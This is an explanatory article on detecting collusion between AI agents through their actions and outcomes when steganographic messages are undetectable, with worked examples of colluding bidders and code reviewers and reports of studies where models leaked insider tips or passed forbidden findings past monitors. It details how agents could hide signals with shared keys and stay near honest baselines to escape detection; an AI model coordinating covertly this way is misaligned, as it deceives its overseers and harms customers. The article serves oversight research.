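# Detecting collusion between AI agents from their actions when their messages reveal nothing

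## Hidden messages and what it means for them to be undetectable

AI agents collude when some of them coordinate against the interests of whoever they work for, or of other people, and do so secretly or without permission. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as placing orders, setting prices, writing code or negotiating. Organisations increasingly run several agents together, or let their agents deal with those of suppliers and customers, and much of this communication is in ordinary language. The obvious safeguard is for an overseer, either a person or another program, to log all the messages and search them for signs of collusion.

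Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, can defeat an overseer who monitors agents' messages. Unlike encryption, which hides only a message's content, steganography also hides the fact that two parties are exchanging secrets. Cryptographers have had a definition of perfectly undetectable steganography since the late 1990s, and language models have made it feasible in ordinary prose. If agents used it, the overseer's log of their messages would be worthless as evidence of collusion. But the agents would still have to act on what they had told each other, and the overseer might detect the collusion from those actions.

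### The prisoners and the warden

The standard example comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two accomplices, locked in separate cells, who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's staff carry the letters, and he permits only letters that he can read in full and that look harmless. He would never deliver an encrypted letter, so the prisoners need to hide the escape plan in letters that read like ordinary news about family and weather. Simmons called this kind of hidden route a "subliminal channel".

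His warden allows letters because he hopes to deceive a prisoner with a forged or altered one. In much of the later theory, the warden only reads the letters. Security researchers call that kind of warden passive, and one who changes or inserts messages active.

The prisoners share a key, a string of random symbols that both memorised before their arrest. The recipient uses it to extract a hidden message, such as an hour and a door, from a letter about the weather. In a good scheme, the warden cannot do the same without the key, even if he knows exactly how the prisoners would hide a message.

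### A definition of undetectable

Invisible ink hides a message only until the warden thinks of heating the paper. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that does not depend on what the warden thinks of. He treated the warden's job as a statistical test. Innocent letters follow a probability distribution, $P_C$, and letters with hidden content follow another, $P_S$. The warden may know both distributions perfectly, and only has to decide which one produced a given letter.

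Cachin measured the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible letter $x$. The fraction is the probability that an innocent writer produces that letter divided by the probability that a plotter does, and the logarithm converts this ratio into bits of evidence. Weighting by $P_C(x)$ averages the evidence over the letters that innocent writers send. The divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case the scheme is perfectly secure.

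If innocent and message-carrying letters have the same distribution, no test can help the warden tell them apart. Any test amounts to a rule that sets, for each possible letter, the probability that he raises the alarm on reading it. His overall alarm rate is the average of that probability over the letters he receives, so it is the same for both kinds of letter. If he raises the alarm over 30% of the plotters' letters, he also raises it over 30% of everyone else's. Changing the rule changes both rates equally, even if the new rule comes from a faster computer or a cleverer reader.

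Unlike zero divergence, a small divergence gives less protection as the prisoners send more letters. Suppose the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner. If the divergence is 0.1 bits per letter, Cachin's bound implies that he misses at least 93% of the message-carrying letters. Over a hundred independent letters, the divergence adds up to 10 bits, and the bound then allows a test that misses only about one plot in a thousand.

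The equality has to hold for the whole correspondence, not just for each message separately. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, restate the theory for AI agents and give a simple example of a case where this fails. An honest agent sends the results of two independent coin flips, while a covert agent flips once and sends the result twice. Each of the covert agent's bits looks fair on its own, but an overseer who compares them finds that they always match, whereas honest bits would match half the time.

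Pandey and colleagues mainly study a personal assistant that can see a user's private records and delegates a routine task to an agent in the cloud. They assume the overseer knows how private records are distributed, how an honest assistant would write, how the cloud agent responds and even which attacks to suspect, but not the particular record behind each message. They prove that when the covert assistant's messages have the same distribution as an honest one's, no test can detect it better than chance. They also ran an experiment in which a small open model wrote short incident reports that a receiver used to choose among 16 routes. A sender designed to preserve the distribution of messages let a decoder recover a private bit irrelevant to the task in 97.7% of rounds. A monitor designed around a related hiding method scored 0.54 against this sender, where 0.5 is chance.

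This required no key. Anyone can run the decoder on any message, honest or not, and get a bit, but checking whether the bit is true requires the private record.

### What the guarantee depends on

In the standard theory, colluders need a shared key, and for perfect security it must be random, as long as the hidden content and never reused. A short key stretched by ordinary cryptographic means gives a slightly weaker guarantee: no overseer with a feasible amount of computing power can do noticeably better than chance at telling whether a hidden message is present. Agents from different companies might start without a common key, but they could still establish one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can agree on a key covertly if each has a public cryptographic identity, which several proposals for governing AI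 agents would give them. It also cites a newer scheme, by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, that doesn't need such identities.

The colluders must also know the distribution of innocent messages well enough to reproduce it. For human letters this was always the obstacle, since nobody can write down the probability of every letter a prisoner might send. A language model computes an explicit probability for each next word, which is the main reason this old theory now matters in practice. Colluders can still fail to meet the condition, because "innocent" means what an honest agent would have written in that situation. If they misjudge that, the divergence is again above zero.

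Finally, the overseer only reads the messages. An active overseer could have a second model rephrase every message before delivery, which would remove anything hidden in the wording but not what an agent hides in its choice of what to say. For example, if an agent reports three finished jobs, the order in which it lists them survives rewording, and shuffling the order as well may break the work. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, prove that ideal paraphrasing caps the amount of hidden information at the amount of variety in the messages' meanings, but they doubt that agents could reach this limit in practice.

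### Secret collusion

The same work brought the prisoners' problem to language-model agents in general and opened the debate over what an overseer can still do. Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. Secret collusion is collusion through steganography, over channels that look innocuous. In their setting, the overseer can listen on every channel between every group of agents, and the agents may encrypt only what the overseer can decrypt.

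They also explain why agents might end up colluding without anyone having planned it. Suppose an agent's objective combines a main goal, such as increasing the value of a portfolio, with conditions on how to reach it, such as committing no fraud. Both open and secret collusion help with the main goal. Open collusion lowers the agent's score on the conditions, because the overseer sees it and imposes a penalty. Secret collusion avoids that penalty, so it scores higher overall than either open collusion or honest work. Training towards a badly specified objective could therefore push agents into secret collusion. The argument doesn't assume that the agents intend to deceive.

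An overseer with a precise model of innocent messages can in principle catch any method that changes their distribution. Perfectly secure steganography leaves that distribution unchanged, so Motwani and colleagues conclude that hidden messages of this kind pose problems that "cannot be overcome through communications monitoring alone".

That claim was about what is possible in principle, and their experiments were much more reassuring. In one case study GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, acted as an investment adviser with inside information and instructions not to share it. It refused to leak the information until it and the user had some background knowledge in common that the overseer supposedly lacked. It then hid the tip in harmless-looking text. The code was crude and statistically detectable, so the case is evidence that a model would leak when it expected to get away with it, but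 not that it could leak undetectably. In group tests, GPT-4 agents got a hidden message past an overseer about 26% of the time. GPT-4 could not encrypt messages properly unaided, but it could with a tool for running code. Motwani and colleagues judged that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of 2024, but warned that abilities were rising fast.

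Later agents have needed less help. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that several pairings of language-model agents learned, just by interacting repeatedly, to pass on a confidential finding, even though their instructions forbade it and a monitor read every message. This weakens the reassurance of 2024, although getting past one monitor is far from defeating every possible test.

### Messages, actions and outcomes

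Everything so far concerns one kind of evidence, and an overseer has others. Take two agents that bid for rival haulage firms in an online auction and exchange notes about road closures. Message monitoring looks for collusion in the notes. Behavioural monitoring looks for it in the pattern of the agents' actions: whether, say, one of them regularly bids high just when the other needs to win. Outcome-based monitoring looks at results, such as what customers end up paying and which firms gain. (Some monitors also read the agents' internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it writes, as in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026).)

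*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government's industry department, distinguishes agents that discuss their plans openly, which are the easiest to catch by reading, from agents that settle into high prices tacitly, just by watching each other's moves. Tacit collusion leaves no exchange to read, hidden or otherwise. As evidence that it happens, the framework cites German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. It recommends that the operator of a shared marketplace watch for synchronised price moves, bids that reinforce one another, and correlated responses from supposedly independent participants.

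The boundary between messages and actions is less clear than the haulage example suggests. Reid and colleagues note that agents can signal through the amount or timing of a bid. The last two digits of a price, for example, may be a message. The theory of steganography then applies to them as it does to prose, and colluders could in principle choose the digits so that their distribution looks entirely honest. It is more useful to distinguish the kinds of monitoring by what the overseer tests for. Message monitoring tests for hidden content, while the other two kinds test for a departure from the honest baseline, which is the distribution of actions and outcomes expected if nobody colluded.

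Undetectable messages do not guarantee that the resulting actions and outcomes are undetectable too. They do in the model by Pandey and colleagues, where the cloud agent responds to the visible text by a fixed rule. If the messages there have the honest distribution, so do the messages and actions together, and watching the actions adds nothing. A colluding recipient, however, acts on what it has decoded. Cachin's definition compares only the letters, so it does not cover a prisoner who reads a letter about the weather and then stands at a particular door at midnight.

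The incentive argument above has the same gap. It assumes that secret colluders do better at their main goal than honest agents would, and that the overseer treats them the same as honest agents. Both can be true only if the overseer does not see the better result or cannot tell it from honest success. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore call for methods that detect the consequences of covert communication, and for limits on the harm that undetected agents can do. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) presents one such method. Its comparison lists perfectly secure steganography as undetectable by classical tests and by language models acting as judges, but detectable by a measure based on effects. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) leaves open whether such effects become visible in time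 to prevent the harm.

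## Why a hidden message does not hide its effects

Perfect security constrains only the messages, so an overseer can still check, without reading them, whether the joint distribution of the agents' actions matches what honest agents would produce.

For the two haulage agents from the auction, the answer can be no even though every message looks innocent. Suppose that for each contract, agent A knows whether its firm has a spare lorry, which it does half the time. If agent B knew this too, it could bid low only when A's firm is a real competitor and charge more the rest of the time. A's note mentions two road closures, which an honest agent would put in either order with equal probability. The agents share a key, a list of random bits with one bit per contract. If the bit is 0, A puts the northern closure first to signal a spare lorry and second to signal none. If the bit is 1, A does the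 opposite. B can use the key to read the signal.

The order of the closures is still as random as a fair coin toss, and it is independent of B's bid because the key scrambles the relation between them. A test on the notes therefore finds nothing, even if it includes the bids. But B bids low exactly when A's firm has a spare lorry. An honest B that bid low half the time would match A's lorries by chance in half of the contracts, and would match ten times in a row with a probability of about one in a thousand. An investigator can find this evidence by comparing B's bids with the fleet records of A's firm, without using the notes.

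*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* gives a general reason to expect evidence of collusion in agents' actions. Agents hide messages to achieve something, so the value of the hidden content "must ultimately manifest through the Receiver's actions". This doesn't cover hidden content that nobody acts on, such as an invisible identifier a company might add to its model's text, but such content doesn't help anyone collude either.

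### What agents can do without coordinating

The claim that an honest B would match only by chance rests on a simple fact about probability. Let $z$ stand for everything that both agents may legitimately see, including the visible content of their messages, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ stand for what each sees privately. If the agents have no other contact and no shared source of randomness, the probability of a pair of actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ is a product:

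$$P(a_1, a_2 \mid z, s_1, s_2) = P(a_1 \mid z, s_1)\; P(a_2 \mid z, s_2)$$

Each agent may choose its actions partly at random, but it does so independently of the others. Their actions can still look correlated to somebody who ignores $z$. For instance, two honest hauliers will both bid high when diesel is expensive. That correlation should disappear among contracts with the same diesel price and the same values of everything else in $z$.

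Agents that coordinate from one case to the next violate this equation. Their actions may be more correlated than the shared context explains, or one agent's action may depend on private information that only the other should have.

Agents' actions can be correlated beyond what their shared context explains even if the agents send no messages. Suppose the two hauliers' agents use the next bit of their key to decide which of them will win each auction, and the other bids too high to compete. Each agent bids low half the time, as an honest agent in this market might. But two honest agents bidding independently would both bid low in a quarter of the auctions, while these two never both bid low. Their customers pay more, and the overseer's message log contains no evidence of the collusion because the agents sent no messages about it.

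*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) states the general result that agents who share randomness but cannot communicate can produce any joint distribution of actions, as long as they are free to choose all the actions themselves. The shared randomness need not be secret. In the paper's example, every agent feeds the same time stamp into the same random number generator. A secret key still helps colluders, because an overseer who guesses the rule cannot work out whose turn it is. The agents can also choose a joint distribution that differs from the honest one by as little as they like, which makes the overseer's job harder.

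The agents have to communicate when they want to respond to something they did not choose, such as whether A's firm has a lorry to spare. Cuff and colleagues analyse the case in which one agent's action, $X$, is assigned at random and the other agent picks its own action, $Y$. Without communication, $Y$ is independent of $X$, even if the agents share a key. To make the two dependent, the first agent must send at least $I(X;Y)$ bits per action, where $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. A has to send one bit per contract for B to match A's lorries every time, though about 0.53 bits is enough for B to match 90% of the time.

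An overseer can also use the same result in reverse. If a long run of records shows B matching A's lorries 90% of the time, then at least 0.53 bits per contract have reached B by some route, even if nobody can find it. The route may be innocent, for example if B's firm counted the lorries in A's yard. The overseer therefore needs to know what B was entitled to see, or needs some substitute, such as a comparable agent that received the same message but cannot decode it.

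Some collusion leaves neither mark. Two agents might agree once, before the overseer starts watching, that each will always bid 10% above what it otherwise would. After that they need no messages and no key, and their bids are independent given the context. The agreement changes only each agent's own behaviour, so the overseer can detect it only by comparing those bids with what an honest agent would have bid. The two marks are therefore a good guide to where to look, but a complete test would compare the whole distribution of actions and outcomes with the honest baseline.

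All this evidence also arrives late. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes simulated committees of language-model agents in which some members had secret instructions to push the group towards an option that the evidence did not support. A rule based only on votes for that option scored 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of colluding from honest groups. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing, and in 57% of the attempts no colluder had yet argued publicly for the option. The rule also scored that well only because it was given the option the colluders wanted, which a real overseer would often have to guess.

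### How much harm can stay hidden

If colluders can choose a distribution arbitrarily close to the honest one, the argument needs some connection between how close they stay and how much they can achieve. There is a simple one. Let $x$ be the overseer's complete record of one case, covering the context, messages, actions and outcome. Let $P$ be the distribution of this record when the agents are honest and $Q$ its distribution when they collude. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences:

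$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x) - P(x)|$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no record can occur under both. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event.

Now suppose that harm is a function $h(x)$ of the record and lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. The extra harm that collusion causes on average is then

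$$E_Q[h] - E_P[h] = \sum_x h(x)\,\bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) \;\le\; B \sum_{x:\,Q(x) > P(x)} \bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr) = B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality comes from the best case for the colluders, in which every record they make more likely involves the maximum harm and every record they make less likely involves none.

The same distance determines how well an overseer can detect collusion from one record. A test can fail by flagging an honest group (a false positive) or by missing a colluding one (a false negative). If a test flags groups at random, its two error rates add up to 1. The best possible test flags a group exactly when its record is more likely under $Q$ than under $P$, and its error rates add up to $1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If colluding and honest groups are equally common, that test is right with probability $(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q))/2$.

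Together, these two facts imply that colluders who raise the average harm by $\Delta$ must be at a distance of at least $\Delta/B$ from the honest baseline. Some test on a single record therefore has error rates that sum to at most $1 - \Delta/B$. If one case can cost a customer at most $100,000 and collusion adds $4,000 to the average loss, the distance is at least 0.04. A test with only that guarantee is weak on a single case, but the overseer can apply it to many cases.

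If colluders' records have exactly the same distribution as honest agents' records, the colluders are undetectable, but on average they also cause no more recorded harm than honest agents. This limits the warning by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that agents may embed coordination in ways that are "indistinguishable from benign interaction" even when the overseer sees all communication. The warning holds for messages, but if the actions and outcomes were also indistinguishable, the coordination would achieve nothing that the overseer measures. The bound also applies to the gains that make secret collusion worthwhile in the argument by Motwani and colleagues. If the overseer records those gains, a large gain requires a large distance between the distributions of colluding and honest records.

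### Two reviewers

A small example shows how quickly evidence of collusion builds up. Two AI agents review proposed changes to a program, and a change goes ahead only if both approve it. Honest reviewers each approve 10% of the changes that later turn out to be bad, and they make these mistakes independently, so both approve 1% of bad changes. Now suppose the reviewers collude, using a shared key to choose which bad changes to approve together, and raise joint approvals to 5%. Each still approves 10% of bad changes, so they must also reject together more often. The table compares this pair with a more cautious one that raises joint approvals only to 1.1%.

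| Decision on a bad change | Honest | Colluding, 5% joint approval | Effect on the odds of collusion | Colluding, 1.1% joint approval | Effect on the odds of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 1% | 5% | × 5 | 1.1% | × 1.1 |
| Only one approves | 18% | 10% | × 0.56 | 17.8% | × 0.989 |
| Both reject | 81% | 85% | × 1.05 | 81.1% | × 1.001 |

An overseer who audits each reviewer separately will find nothing wrong, because collusion changes only the joint distribution of their decisions. For the bolder pair, the three rows differ from the honest column by 4, 8 and 4 percentage points, and half the total gives a distance of 0.08. If every bad change that gets through does harm $B$, collusion adds $0.04B$ per case, half the maximum under the bound. The rest of the shift goes into joint rejections, which do no harm.

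A single case provides almost no evidence of collusion. The test with the smallest sum of error rates raises an alarm whenever the reviewers agree, whether they approve or reject. It misses only 10% of the colluding pair's cases but flags 82% of an honest pair's, for a total of 0.92. That many false alarms would make it impractical. An alarm on joint approvals alone has a slightly worse total of 0.96, since it misses 95% of colluding cases, but it would be much more practical because it flags only 1% of honest ones.

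Over many cases, the overseer can keep a running score. Each decision multiplies the odds of collusion by the factor in the table, which is the probability of that decision under collusion divided by its probability under honesty. Adding up the logarithms of these factors is the best way to combine the evidence, by a classical result of Neyman and Pearson. If the reviewers are in fact colluding, the average contribution of a case is

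$$0.05 \ln 5 + 0.10 \ln \tfrac{0.05}{0.09} + 0.85 \ln \tfrac{0.85}{0.81} \approx 0.063$$

This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but with the colluding distribution first and measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, so the overseer needs about 110 cases. By then, the colluders will have let through five or six bad changes, compared with one for an honest pair.

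The figure of 110 cases is an average, and a colluding pair's score at that point has a standard deviation of about 4.2 nats, so roughly one colluding pair in six would still be at 15 to 1 or lower. If the baseline is right, an honest pair has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching odds of 1,000 to 1, however long the overseer watches. The overseer should also consider how common collusion is, because if only one pair in 1,000 colludes, evidence of 1,000 to 1 makes guilt about as likely as innocence.

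The cautious pair is much harder to catch. Its distance from honesty is 0.002, so each case provides only about 0.00006 nats of evidence, and the overseer needs about 115,000 bad changes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Few organisations will collect that many for one pair of reviewers. The cautious pair's extra rate of joint approval is a fortieth of the other pair's, but catching it takes about a thousand times as many cases, because for small departures from honesty the evidence per case shrinks with the square of the departure. The cautious pair also does more total damage before the odds reach that level, approving about 115 extra bad changes, compared with four or five for the other pair.

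In this example, the shared key also makes the colluders harder to detect. Without it, they could still get 5% of bad changes through if each independently approved about 22% of them. But this would raise both agents' individual approval rates, and the overseer would need only about 53 cases to detect them from those rates.

### What the overseer has to know

The calculation above assumed that the overseer knew a great deal, including the exact distribution the colluders had chosen. The bound guarantees that a good test exists, but not that anyone knows which test it is. Real records contain far more than two decisions, and agents can depart from honesty in many ways. Even if the best test is known, running it may be infeasible. Suppose honest agents choose at random and colluding ones follow the output of a good pseudorandom generator. Over a long record the two distributions are very far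 apart, but distinguishing them would take an impractical amount of computing.

An overseer can avoid both problems by testing for harm directly. An alarm could go off with probability $h(x)/B$, so that more harmful cases are more likely to trigger it. Whatever method colluders use, their probability of triggering it is exactly $\Delta/B$ higher than that of honest agents. The overseer needs to know how much harm honest agents would do, but nothing about the collusion. So if harm is easy to compute from the record, collusion that defeats every feasible test cannot do much extra harm. In the reviewers' case, this test amounts to counting joint approvals. The count alone provides about 0.041 nats of evidence per case, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 167 cases, compared with 110 using the full table. If the colluders jointly approve 5% of bad changes, they cannot reduce the evidence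 below that level by rearranging the other outcomes. This is the best argument for outcome-based monitoring, although the method works less well where harm varies widely from case to case for innocent reasons, as trading losses do.

Every version of the test needs a baseline for how often honest reviewers jointly approve bad changes. That rate might be 5%, for example, if they tend to overlook the same difficult faults. Detecting a small effect also requires a very accurate baseline. After 115,000 cases, an overseer who believes the honest rate is 1% when it is really 1.1% will have the same overwhelming evidence against innocent reviewers. The cautious pair is also safe because hardly anyone could know the honest rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

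In general, an overseer cannot skip the baseline and test directly for correlation that the agents' shared context does not explain. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves this for contexts that include a continuous quantity, such as an exact temperature, so that no two cases ever have quite the same context. Suppose a test keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% for every possible way in which honest agents might respond to the context. The theorem implies that the test also catches each possible form of collusion at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. Collecting more cases does not help, because some sufficiently intricate honest response to the context could always have produced the same pattern.

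The theorem assumes that the overseer knows nothing about how honest agents respond, but a modest amount of knowledge is enough to avoid its conclusion. If the context takes only a few values, the overseer can test for correlation between the agents' actions within each value. A valid test also exists if the overseer knows how one agent's actions depend on the context, perhaps from many runs of a trusted agent on the same cases. Shah and Peters propose predicting each agent's action from the context and checking whether the two agents' prediction errors are correlated, which works if the predictions are accurate enough.

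Suppose two honest bidders both vary their bids more on busy days. The errors in predicting their bids are uncorrelated, but large errors tend to occur on the same days. A test for any dependence between the errors, rather than only for correlation, would therefore wrongly flag the bidders as colluding.

The last requirement, that the record contain the harm, is the hardest to check. Suppose that one in ten of the bad changes the reviewers see is dangerous and the rest are minor. The colluders both approve 10% of the dangerous changes and both reject the others. They never both approve a minor change, but each approves a separate 10% of them. Across all bad changes, they both approve 1%, disagree on 18% and both reject 81%, exactly as honest reviewers would. An overseer who records only the decisions therefore can't detect the collusion from any number of cases, even though ten times as many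 dangerous changes get through. If the overseer also recorded how serious each fault was, about 160 cases would be enough for odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of collusion.

The bound still holds in this example because it covers only harm that is a function of the recorded variables. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that exploit the same kind of gap. They lower an agent's reward by feeding it false observations, while keeping the distribution of what it observes nearly or exactly the same as usual.

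An audit can miss a message's effect because it lacks context, just as it can when it lacks a measure of harm. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* considers an overseer who audits a message by testing what it enables its receiver to do. The sender can combine the secret with a fact that is available only when the agents are doing their real work, so that neither is useful without the other. If the audit lacks this fact, the receiver performs no better even after decoding the message.

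The same paper proves that for any finite list of audited tasks, some hidden message has no effect on any of them but still helps with a task that is not on the list. However, such a message is useless to the colluders for every task on the list. Adding a task to the audit can therefore never let more messages go undetected, and if the overseer audits the tasks where collusion would do the most damage, undetected messages cannot help with those tasks.

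## Honest agents that act alike

The honest code reviewers in the last example made their mistakes independently, so both approved a bad change only 1% of the time. Real language models often make the same mistakes. Two agents may run on the same model, and even rival companies train their models on much of the same text. The agents may also have the same instructions and read the same misleading evidence. An overseer who treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of collusion will accuse agents that have never exchanged a message.

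### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the comparison used only the questions that both got wrong. On those questions, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

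Common origins explain part of this, since pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. But pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though there was no publicly stated link between them. An overseer who saw only those answers might well suspect a secret channel.

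The problem seems to grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Their measure of similarity is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the rise.

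Three studies from 2026 found that different models often make similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

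Using models from different families does not reliably prevent shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models, both accepted the same false claim. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activations, joint acceptance rose slightly. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

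### What this does to the two reviewers

If two reviewers wrongly approve bad changes at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, then, as Gorbett and colleagues set out,

$$P(\text{both approve}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For reviewers who each approve 10% of bad changes, this is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. The table shows what happens if the reviewers are honest but the overseer still uses the old test, which compares an honest joint approval rate of 1% with a colluding rate of 5%.

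| Correlation between honest reviewers' mistakes | Both approve a bad change | Average evidence of collusion per case, in nats | Cases until the odds reach 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.051 | Odds fall |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0 | No trend |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 0.013 | About 530 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 0.049 | About 140 |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 0.062 | About 110 |

Above a correlation of about 0.20, the test will eventually flag any honest pair as colluding, and more cases only make the overseer more confident in the mistake. The last three correlations are real measurements. Gorbett and colleagues found 0.25 for the models' written verdicts, while Kohli found 0.39 in the main experiment and 0.44 when the same nine models judged which of two answers was better. Neither study measured code reviewers with a 10% error rate, so the exact figures may not carry over. But at 0.44, honest reviewers would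 look just like the pair that colluded to let 5% of bad changes through.

Correcting the baseline prevents the false accusation but makes real collusion much harder to detect. If honest reviewers jointly approve 4.5% of bad changes, a pair that raises this rate to 5% goes undetected for about 9,200 cases on average, rather than 110. Even a pair that adds four percentage points, as in the original example, takes about 460 cases to detect by counting joint approvals, up from 167.

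The honest pair with a correlation of 0.44 also does as much damage as the colluding pair. The operator therefore has reason to act on a high rate of joint approval whatever its cause. If the cause is shared blind spots, though, the remedy is a different kind of reviewer rather than an investigation.

### Why the shared context is hard to allow for

Honest agents' mistakes can be correlated even if the agents act independently given what they both see. Suppose one bad change in ten is hard to spot. Two reviewers each approve 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the others, and their mistakes are independent within each group. Each reviewer approves 10% of bad changes overall, but they jointly approve 3.25%, which is a correlation of 0.25. An overseer who knew which changes were hard could test each group separately and would find no correlation in either.

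Usually nobody knows exactly what makes a case hard for a model. Kohli tried to control for difficulty by grouping items according to how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among the items within each group, which removes any correlation between models that the grouping doesn't explain. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation close to the actual 0.39. Used as a test for collusion, this method would have wrongly flagged nine models that had answered the same questions separately.

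More detailed records of the context do not necessarily solve the problem, because they can include continuous quantities, to which the impossibility theorem by Shah and Peters applies. Their proof starts with a pair of dependent agents and constructs an honest pair with almost identical records. It does this by writing one agent's action into the far decimal places of the context, such as the fifteenth digit of a temperature. The honest agents can then both follow that digit without any contact, and a test that flags the first pair will also flag the second.

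No human reviewer would respond to the fifteenth digit of a temperature. Two copies of a language model come closer to this worst case because both apply the same complicated function to every word of the prompt.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that colluders far from the honest baseline are detectable, because that result concerned a single known baseline. Here the overseer must avoid accusing agents that follow any of countless honest rules. A test that rarely flags agents following any one of these rules also rarely flags agents following a random mixture of them. Some mixture comes as close as one likes to the colluders' distribution, so the test rarely flags the colluders either. This holds even for the dependent distributions that Shah and Peters show are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every honest one.

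The overseer can solve this problem by ruling out most of those honest responses, for example by knowing how one agent responds to the context. Shah and Peters propose a test of prediction errors that requires the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than one over the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, this roughly means the overseer would need to know each reviewer's probability of approval to well within 0.1. The test can also miss colluders who approve together on some kinds of change and deliberately disagree on others, because their average correlation can be zero.

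### Building an honest baseline

Unlike investigators of human suspects, overseers of AI agents can run the agents again. For each bad change, an overseer could give exactly the same material to fresh copies of both reviewers that have no way to communicate. If copies of the first reviewer approve change $i$ with probability $a_i$, and copies of the second with probability $b_i$, then the honest rate of joint approval is the average of $a_i b_i$ over all the changes. This accounts for the entire context without anyone having to work out which parts matter. Even a single copy of each reviewer per change gives the right average, though with more noise.

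*Colosseum* (2026), an audit of cooperating language-model agents, includes a control of this kind. For each of 19 models, the audit ran the same tasks with and without a secret channel, using the same ten random seeds. Two agents chosen at random got the channel, and nothing in their instructions hinted at collusion. Any systematic difference between the two versions must therefore come from the channel, not from the agents' similarity.

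The copies have to match the live agents closely. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when each answer was drawn independently. A link appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Copies that run with different seeds or examples could therefore give the wrong baseline. An overseer who counts linked cases as separate pieces of evidence will also be overconfident.

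For groups of more than two agents, the overseer also has to measure how often the whole group acts alike. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs do not determine how often everyone fails together. In a pool of 67 language models from 21 providers, all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that a baseline built from pairs could make a large honest group appear to be colluding.

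Isolation can also remove honest discussion or leave collusion in place. Honest reviewers who are allowed to discuss a change will probably agree more often than isolated copies, so the copies' rate of agreement would be too low a baseline for them. Copies that inherit the colluders' memory may inherit their secret key and continue to coordinate without messages. Clearing the memory removes such a key, but not a habit that training has built into the model.

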